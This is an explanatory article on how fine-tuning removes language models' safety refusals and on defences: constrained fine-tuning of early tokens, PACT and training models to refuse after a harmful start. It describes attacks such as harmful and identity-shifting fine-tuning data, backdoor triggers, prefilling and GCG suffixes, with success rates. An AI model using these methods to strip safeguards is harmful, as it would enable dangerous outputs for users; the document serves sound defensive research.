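# Whether protecting the first few tokens keeps reasoning models safe under fine-tuning

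## Refusal, fine-tuning and the reasoning trace

Chat models typically refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. Developers instil this behaviour in a late stage of training called safety alignment, but further training on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) can remove it, sometimes unintentionally. One family of defences tries to prevent this by keeping the first few words of a model's output close to what the original, safe model would have written. Researchers developed these defences on chat models that begin their reply at once. Reasoning models first write a trace, a stretch of intermediate reasoning that can run to many paragraphs, and then give their final answer. Whether these defences still work in a reasoning model depends on what its first few words are and how much they influence whether it refuses.

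### Tokens, losses and measures

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ already written, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ is therefore a product over positions,

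$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for everything written before position $t$. Every token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it, so an unusual opening can change the whole of what follows.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies prompts together with the outputs that the model ought to give, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until those outputs become more probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and the training loss for one example splits up by position:

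$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is small where the model already gave the example's token a high probability and large where it did not. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the weight change, follows much the same pattern, so fine-tuning changes the weights most in response to positions where the model's predictions differ from the training data. With respect to the model's vocabulary scores at position $t$, the gradient equals the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the example's token. This difference shrinks to zero as the probability of that token approaches one.

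To see how far a model has moved at a given position, researchers compare its next-token distribution $p$ there with the distribution $q$ of a reference model. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. A made-up case with only two possible tokens gives a feel for the scale. If the original model opens with "Sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses those figures, the divergence at the first position is about 2.65. If at some later position the probabilities merely drift from 55/45 to 60/40, it is about 0.005.

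The outcome that matters to users is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Most of the figures below come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts towards the ASR, so partly harmful replies that score 4 don't count.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Companies that keep their models' weights private have sold fine-tuning as a service. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired outputs, OpenAI trains the model on them, and the customer then queries the fine-tuned model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied what an attacker could do as a customer who controlled only the training data. They tested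 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights are public.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
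| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message.)

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five updates to the weights on Llama-2. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had lost its refusals generally rather than memorised a few bad answers. The identity-shifting examples trained the model to present itself as an obedient agent and to open its replies with a fixed phrase of agreement. They contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried flagged them.

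The last two rows are in some ways harder for a provider to deal with, because the training data contains nothing harmful for a filter to catch. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, yet one pass over either was enough to weaken refusals in both models. Larger learning rates and smaller batches did more damage. The choice of harmless data also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers selected benign examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them degraded safety. From here on, "harmful fine-tuning" covers both deliberate attacks and accidents, since a defence that acts on the training procedure has to deal with both.

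Mixing refusals into the customer's data helps, but it does not restore the original model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. These results are a reason to look at the loss function, which only the provider of the fine-tuning service controls.

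That setting is shrinking at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Anyone can still fine-tune models with public weights. A protective loss can help a well-meaning developer avoid accidental damage to these models, but an attacker who runs the training can leave it out.

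### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for why a handful of examples can undo safety training that used thousands or millions. Their explanation has shaped most of the later work on the subject. They argued that safety training takes a shortcut by changing the model's output distribution mainly at the first few tokens, enough to make the reply start with a refusal, and leaving the rest roughly as it was. They called this shallow safety alignment. Deep safety alignment would let a model return to refusing even after it had begun a harmful reply.

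Let $h$ be a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability given the prompt $x$ is $\pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$. In an extreme case, training could drive the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The harmful answer would then never appear in ordinary use, and the model would pass every standard safety test. But if anything got the model past $h_1$, the model would produce the rest of the answer.

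Real models open most of their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To measure the effect of such phrases, Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the base models, which had gone through general pretraining but no safety training. The base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully. The researchers then used prefilling, which means they fixed the first words of the output and let the model continue from there. The rate fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same longer phrase, the base Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

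A model with no safety training looks nearly safe when someone else writes the first five or six words of a refusal for it. Pretraining is enough to explain this, because text that opens with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to comply. The experiment shows that safety training could make a model look nearly safe by changing only those first few words, but it doesn't show that safety training works this way.

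The per-token KL curve is relevant to that second point. Qi, Panda and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI instruction with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused after fine-tuning. At each token position in the answer, they computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. The comparison at position $t$ takes the preceding harmful tokens as given, so a low value deep in the answer means that the safety-trained model would continue the harmful text much as the base model would.

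Prefilling harmful text confirms that reading in behaviour. As the researchers fixed more and more tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the output, the safety-trained models' ASR climbed from near zero to over 50%. (Training a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal can reduce this weakness.)

The training data is part of the explanation. People who write model answers for supervised training do not write replies that begin giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own outputs. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is not penalized for what it would have said next. The loss function also contributes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the effect to gradients that concentrate on early positions,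 because early tokens affect every later prediction while late tokens contribute only their own loss terms. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result with a theoretical argument that a model tends to continue a response the way it began. Safety training therefore has little to correct at late positions, and the next-token distributions there stay close to the base model's through successive updates. Both accounts fit the gradient formula above. After "I cannot", the base model already gives the rest of a refusal a high probability, and high-probability tokens yield small gradients.

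### What an attack changes, step by step

If safety training sits mostly in the first few tokens, fine-tuning should be able to undo it by changing those tokens, and quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues followed the process in Llama-2-7B-Chat as they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, with a batch size of 64. Before training, the model's loss on the harmful answers was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones, which is what one would expect of a model that strongly prefers to open with a refusal. The gradients at those positions were correspondingly large. ASR rose as follows:

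| Gradient steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The researchers also measured how far the fine-tuned model had diverged from the safe original, this time on the fine-tuned model's own replies to the HEx-PHI instructions. The divergence was greatest at the opening tokens and much smaller later in the reply. This result only shows a correlation between the change in the early tokens and the loss of refusals, which some other change in the weights might have caused. A direct test is to keep the model's predictions for the early tokens from changing during fine-tuning and see whether it still refuses. This is also how the defence, constrained fine-tuning, works.

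Harmless data produced a similar pattern for a different reason. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on SQL Create Context, where the task is to turn questions into database queries, and on Samsum, where it is to summarise dialogues. After ten gradient steps, ASR had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with SQL Create Context and 22.1% with Samsum. More than 600 steps brought it to only 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first ten. The early positions again had the largest gradients. The researchers traced this to the cheerful openings that chat models learn for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the task examples go straight to the answer. Correcting that habit takes large updates at the first positions, and the researchers hypothesise that these updates may also alter the refusal phrases that occupy the same positions.

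All of these are older chat models, and OpenAI has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Researchers still accept the general finding, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats shallow alignment as an established property of current models. In the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) add that shallow alignment explains various weaknesses of safety training, but not all of them. None of the models in these experiments writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

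### Two first tokens

A reasoning model responds to a prompt with a trace, then a marker that ends the thinking, then the final answer, which the user receives as the reply. It generates all of this in one pass, token by token. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that the choice between refusing and complying in a chat model must occur at the boundary between prompt and reply, because with no trace, the first token is already part of the reply. In a reasoning model, the choice could occur at the boundary between prompt and trace, at any point within the trace, or at the transition from the trace to the final answer.

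The phrase "first token" is therefore ambiguous. If a trace runs to $n$ tokens and the end-of-thinking marker counts as one, the final answer starts at position $n + 2$. After an 800-token trace, a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" would begin at position 802. A defence that protects the first five positions of the output covers only the first few words of the trace. If it counts from the end-of-thinking marker instead, it covers the first words of the final answer, which the model writes with the whole trace already in its context.

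Some evidence suggests that the positions that matter for safety can move when the layout of the output changes. *ShallowDefend* describes a model that writes an assessment, commits to a decision at a particular token, and then replies. The KL divergence between the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token rather than at the first tokens, and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. The designers built the model to behave this way, so the result can't be assumed to hold for reasoning models that learned to produce traces through other training. It does show that safety concentrates at the very first tokens because of how a model learns to lay out its output, and that a different layout can concentrate it elsewhere.

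The argument for protecting a chat model's opening tokens is that they determine whether the model refuses. In a reasoning model, refusal may be determined hundreds of tokens later, or at several points along the way, so it is unclear whether the protection still works.

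## Constraining the first tokens during fine-tuning

Constrained fine-tuning changes the loss but keeps the training data the same. Training still moves the model towards the wording of the examples, but at the first few positions of the output this effect weakens quickly as the model diverges from the safe original. Qi and colleagues proposed the method in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, both as a defence and to test their account of shallow alignment.

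### The loss

For one training example with prompt $x$ and output $y$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a frozen copy of the safe original, and $y_t$ is the example's token at position $t$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta_t$, which the developer chooses for each position, sets how tight the constraint is there.

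The formula is easier to read in terms of the gap between the two models' log probabilities for the example's token:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gap starts at zero, because the two models are identical before training, and turns negative as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. Each position contributes $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$ to the loss.

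When $\beta_t$ is close to zero, this term is approximately a constant plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The error is at most $\beta_t \Delta_t^2 / 2$. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the term approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$. This limit is zero when the tuned model gives the token at least as much probability as the original did, so the example no longer pushes the token's probability up.

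Qi and colleagues prove that this large-$\beta$ loss reaches zero only if the tuned model's distribution matches the original's. Their proof assumes that any token in the vocabulary could come next in the training data. A few hundred examples don't satisfy this, since most contexts occur once, with a single next token. In those contexts, the loss is also zero whenever the tuned model gives that token a higher probability than the original did, so it has no gradient that would raise the probability further or lower it back to the original value.

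### The gradient weight

The gradient shows what happens between these extremes. At each position it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t) = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The right-hand form rearranges the expression in terms of the ratio $r_t$, the factor by which the token's probability has risen. At the start, $r_t = 1$, so the weight is 1 for any $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues explain that the loss includes the factor $2/\beta_t$ to keep the gradient comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning until the weight starts to shrink.

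Suppose the safe original gives a harmful opening token a probability of 0.001, and fine-tuning has raised it to 0.01. Then $\Delta_t = \log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. With $\beta_t = 2$ the weight is $2/(1+100)$, or about 0.02, so the example's pull on that token has nearly gone. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is still about 0.89. The formula gives these weights as the probability rises from 0.001:

| Probability under the tuned model | Weight, β = 2 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
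|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.000008 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The weight is never negative, so the constraint can slow the learning of a token but not reverse it. The weight depends on the ratio of the token's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original. If the original already gave a token a probability of 0.5, this ratio can't exceed 2, and the weight stays at or above 0.4 even with $\beta_t = 2$. The constraint therefore leaves openings that were already likely under the original model fairly easy to learn, but makes very unlikely ones very hard to learn.

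The weight scales the gradient, but AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The weight's effect therefore depends on how much a constrained position contributes relative to the other positions, and a weight of 0.02 doesn't mean that the model changes fifty times more slowly.

Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a reinforcement-learning problem that rewards a model for suiting the customer's task and applies a KL penalty at every position for departing from the original model. They treat each training token as preferable to the original model's output, express that preference through the problem's optimal solution, and drop a KL term that can't be negative. This leaves a lower bound on the objective, and maximising that bound is equivalent to minimising the loss above. In this problem, $\beta_t$ is the size of the KL penalty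 at position $t$. The loss itself uses only the probability of the training token at each position, so it never computes a full KL divergence.

### Results on two chat models

Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for every later token, so the constraint is tightest on tokens 2 to 5. If a token's probability rises tenfold, its weight falls to 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 from the sixth onwards.

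The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on three kinds of attack data (harmful examples, identity-shifting examples and backdoor poisoning) and three harmless tasks (Samsum, SQL Create Context and GSM8k, a set of mathematics word problems). They used the same 100 harmful examples as in the earlier experiments and expanded the identity-shifting set from 10 examples to 100. Backdoor poisoning aims to make a model refuse harmful requests as usual but answer them when a secret trigger phrase appears. They trained for 25 passes over the attack data and 3 over the harmless data. Each cell below gives the ASR on HEx-PHI for the original model, then after ordinary fine-tuning, then after constrained fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

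| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% / 88.9% / 4.6% | 1.8% / 81.6% / 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 0% / 79.5% / 8.1% | 0% / 83.6% / 9.1% |
| Backdoor poisoning, no trigger | 1.5% / 7.6% / 1.9% | 1.8% / 2.0% / 1.5% |
| Backdoor poisoning, with trigger | 1.7% / 90.9% / 10.9% | 1.8% / 82.3% / 1.9% |
| Samsum | 1.5% / 23.4% / 3.2% | 1.8% / 2.0% / 2.4% |
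| SQL Create Context | 1.5% / 15.4% / 3.2% | 1.8% / 2.8% / 2.4% |
| GSM8k | 1.5% / 3.3% / 2.0% | 1.8% / 2.9% / 1.7% |

The constraint removed most of the effect of every attack on both models. Identity shifting was the hardest attack to counter overall. After it, the models still gave harmful answers to 8% to 9% of harmful requests, all of which they had previously refused. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data hardly reduced Gemma's safety, so only the Llama figures provide much evidence about how well the constraint prevents accidental damage.

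A defence of this kind is useful only if the fine-tuned model still performs well on the customer's task. The next table lists task performance in the same order. Samsum and SQL scores measure word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-1), and GSM8k scores are the share of correct answers.

| Task | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 / 51.7 / 50.1 | 36.0 / 51.5 / 51.9 |
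| SQL Create Context | 14.9 / 99.1 / 98.5 | 88.0 / 99.2 / 98.6 |
| GSM8k | 25.5 / 41.7 / 37.4 | 28.5 / 63.3 / 63.6 |

The one noticeable cost is on GSM8k with Llama, where the constraint gave up about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning.

### What the schedule and the warm-up contribute

To check that the emphasis on early tokens mattered, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat again with the same $\beta$ at every position.

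| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Early-token schedule | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 0.5 throughout | β = 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Samsum, score | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL Create Context, score | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
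| GSM8k, accuracy | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

A weak constraint on every token barely helped against the harmful examples. A strong constraint on every token was the safest setting in all three attacks, but it left GSM8k accuracy at 2.1%, compared with 25.5% for the original model. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens is a compromise that keeps most of the safety and usefulness. The later tokens also matter somewhat, since tightening the constraint on them lowered the attack success rate further.

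The constrained runs differed from the ordinary ones in another way. Their learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, a practice known as warm-up. The reason lies in the gradient weight, which is exactly 1 at the start. The first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, which needed only four steps on harmful examples to undo most of Llama's refusals. Without small initial steps, much of the damage could happen before the constraint took hold. In their appendix, Qi and colleagues separate the two ingredients:

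| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

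Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constraint. That is true for the attacks, where warm-up alone left the ASR at 44.8% or higher. But on Samsum, warm-up alone cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone barely reduced it. On SQL Create Context, either one was enough by itself. A developer who worries only about accidental damage from harmless data might get most of the benefit from warm-up alone, with no loss of task performance on these three datasets.

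### A test on newer models

The original experiments used chat models from 2023 and 2024. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested constrained fine-tuning as a baseline on five newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families. After 20 passes over harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning left every model with an ASR of 96% to 97% on HEx-PHI. With constrained fine-tuning, ASR ranged from 4.3% on Llama-3.1-8B to 14.0% on Qwen2.5-3B, which had started at 8.7%. Across five safety benchmarks, the average harmfulness score was 0.629 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.089 with the constraint.

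Goel and colleagues' own method adds a KL penalty over the whole response, not just the opening tokens, and strengthens it when a separate classifier or a judge model rates the current training batch as risky. The resulting ASRs ranged from 1.7% to 9.1%, equal to or lower than those of constrained fine-tuning on every model. Developers can thus limit the constraint's effect on harmless training data either by restricting it to early positions or by relaxing it on harmless batches. The second approach doesn't depend on where in the output refusal happens.

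### PACT: constraining words instead of positions

A third option is to constrain particular vocabulary tokens wherever they might appear. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a version called PACT in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. It is based on the observation that refusals use a small set of words.

To find those words, the researchers have a safety-trained model answer a set of harmful requests. They then feed the answers, token by token, to both that model and its base model. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary they average the difference in probability over all requests $x$ and positions $t$:

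$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big].$$

The 50 tokens with the highest $d(v)$ form each model's set of safety tokens, $S$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also a comma, "or" and "but".

Wang and colleagues tested whether these safety tokens affect behaviour by changing their scores in Qwen2.5-7B at every step of generation. Raising the scores cut the attack success rate on the JailbreakBench benchmark from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens instead gave a rate of 35.0%, so general disruption of the text doesn't explain the drop. Banning the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. The tokens are evidently enough to cause a refusal, but the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them.

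During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in S} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}, \qquad q_t(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(u)}.$$

$T$ is the number of positions in the answer, $p_t$ is the tuned model's distribution restricted to the safety tokens, and $\lambda$ is 3 in the main experiments. The target $q_t$ comes from the original safe model, with extra weight on the tokens that have the highest $d(v)$. Because only the target is weighted this way, the loss would penalize even an unchanged copy of the original and push it towards those tokens. PACT can therefore move a model back towards refusal wording, which the loss of Qi and colleagues cannot do.

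When the training answer is harmful, the safe original's predictions make a poor target, because a shallowly aligned model tends to continue harmful text that it is given. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions that the original makes from the answer alone, without the prompt. The share of these predictions, $c_t$, rises when the tuned model spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than the original does without the prompt. Their formula keeps $c_t$ between about 0.27 and 0.73 in the early part of the answer. Later $c_t$ decays towards zero, so PACT still depends on position.

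The experiments covered four chat models that answer without a reasoning trace. The training sets had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8k, the sentiment task SST-2 or the news-classification task AG News. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, with task accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Ordinary | Constrained fine-tuning | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
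| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8k | 94.5% (81.7%) | 80.0% (56.0%) | 29.5% (80.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | 95.0% (95.9%) | 45.5% (92.3%) | 20.5% (92.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG News | 95.0% (89.9%) | 45.5% (89.3%) | 13.5% (89.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8k | 87.0% (75.6%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 0.0% (75.8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8k | 77.0% (46.4%) | 34.5% (43.7%) | 4.0% (44.2%) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, GSM8k | 86.0% (75.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

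PACT was much safer than constrained fine-tuning in every comparison, with similar or better accuracy in most. The choice of safety tokens accounts for little of this improvement. Wang and colleagues added the method's components one at a time on AG News and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench. A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Mixing predictions made without the prompt into the reference then cut it to 10.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the better reference, which suggests that the original safe model becomes unreliable once harmful text precedes the token being predicted.

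Constrained fine-tuning also does far worse in the table than in Goel and colleagues' results. The choice of benchmark explains some of the gap. The Qwen run on GSM8k had an ASR of 80.0% on HarmBench but only 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though, the ASR was high on both, at 78.5% and 61.3%. Length of training may also matter. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 weight updates, compared with roughly 50 for the harmful examples in the original experiments. Since the gradient weight never reaches zero, small updates could add up over a long run. A missing warm-up could have a similar effect. No one has tested these explanations side by side, so the original paper's low ASRs are best read as what the method can achieve in a short, carefully tuned run.

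### Who can impose the constraint

All of these methods require the defender to run the training, as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service does. Such a company can apply the constraint to every job without identifying malicious customers or harmful examples.

The constraint need not slow training much. The original safe model's probabilities for the training tokens never change, so the provider can compute them once in advance and store one number per token. In Qi and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on Samsum took 910 seconds with the constraint and 865 without it. The overhead was larger in Wang and colleagues' setup, where constrained fine-tuning took 1,590 seconds and PACT took 1,711, compared with 1,071 for ordinary training. PACT also needed 34 GB of memory instead of 19, and choosing its safety tokens requires access to the base model.

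Anyone who fine-tunes a model with public weights can leave the constraint out, so it does not make the released model harder to attack.

Other researchers have tried to build the resistance into the weights before release, which would cover that case too. One such method, Vaccine, did poorly in Qi and colleagues' comparison, with an ASR of 87.3% on Llama-2 after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Goel and colleagues found ASRs between 86% and 89% for Vaccine on their five models.

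Constraining the first few tokens gives only partial protection, even when the provider fully controls the training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to their method, and chat models have lost safety under fine-tuning while their first tokens still looked safe.

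## Training a model to refuse after a harmful start

Constrained fine-tuning protects a model's opening tokens because the model's refusals depend heavily on them. Another approach reduces that dependence by training the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful response. Qi and colleagues tried this on a chat model in the same paper. Other researchers have since extended it to reasoning models, where the harmful start can be a flawed reasoning trace.

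### Safety recovery examples

The training data consists of triplets $(x, h, r)$ of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Qi and colleagues give the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and train it to continue with the refusal. In a typical example, the harmful answer breaks off during the first step of some instructions and is followed by "I cannot fulfill your request."

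They made 256 triplets for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing wrote the harmful answers. To keep the model useful on ordinary requests, they added instructions from Alpaca, paired with the original model's own answers. The loss combines the two kinds of data:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

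The harmful prefix $h_{\le k}$ is part of the input, and the loss covers only the refusal tokens, so training doesn't teach the model to write the prefix. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal from the first token. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. Each batch holds 16 triplets and 64 ordinary examples, so ten passes over the triplets take only 160 updates.

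Recovery examples change the model's predictions later in a harmful answer, where shallow alignment leaves them almost unchanged. At each depth $k$, raising the probability of a refusal's first word leaves less for the next harmful token. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the change reached deeper by measuring KL divergence from the base model on harmful answers. At later tokens, it was much higher for the new model than for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

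The deepened model did far better under prefilling, and somewhat better under two other attacks that leave the weights alone:

| Attack on HEx-PHI | Original, ASR | Deepened, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

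GCG searches for a string of text that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to start by agreeing. The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The recipe also works on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied it with the same number of triplets and the same distribution of prefix lengths. With 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the original model's ASR was between 68.5% and 81.5%, and the deepened model's was 0.6% at every length.

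### Recovery beyond the trained depth

All of these prefixes are shorter than the 100 tokens the training covers. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer ones by prefilling the first part of harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, then checking the next 50 tokens for a refusal. After 500 prefilled tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks, while a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47% to 61% of the time. The trained recovery evidently extends past 100 tokens, but it weakens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strongly deep-aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. These figures may understate safety a little, because the researchers detected refusals by keyword and would miss a model that steered away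 from the harm without a stock phrase.

Their own method leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is writing. In chat models, a short sequence of special tokens, called the assistant header, separates the user's message from the reply. At regular intervals, the serving program copies the unfinished output, inserts the header again, and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program returns it and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original output.

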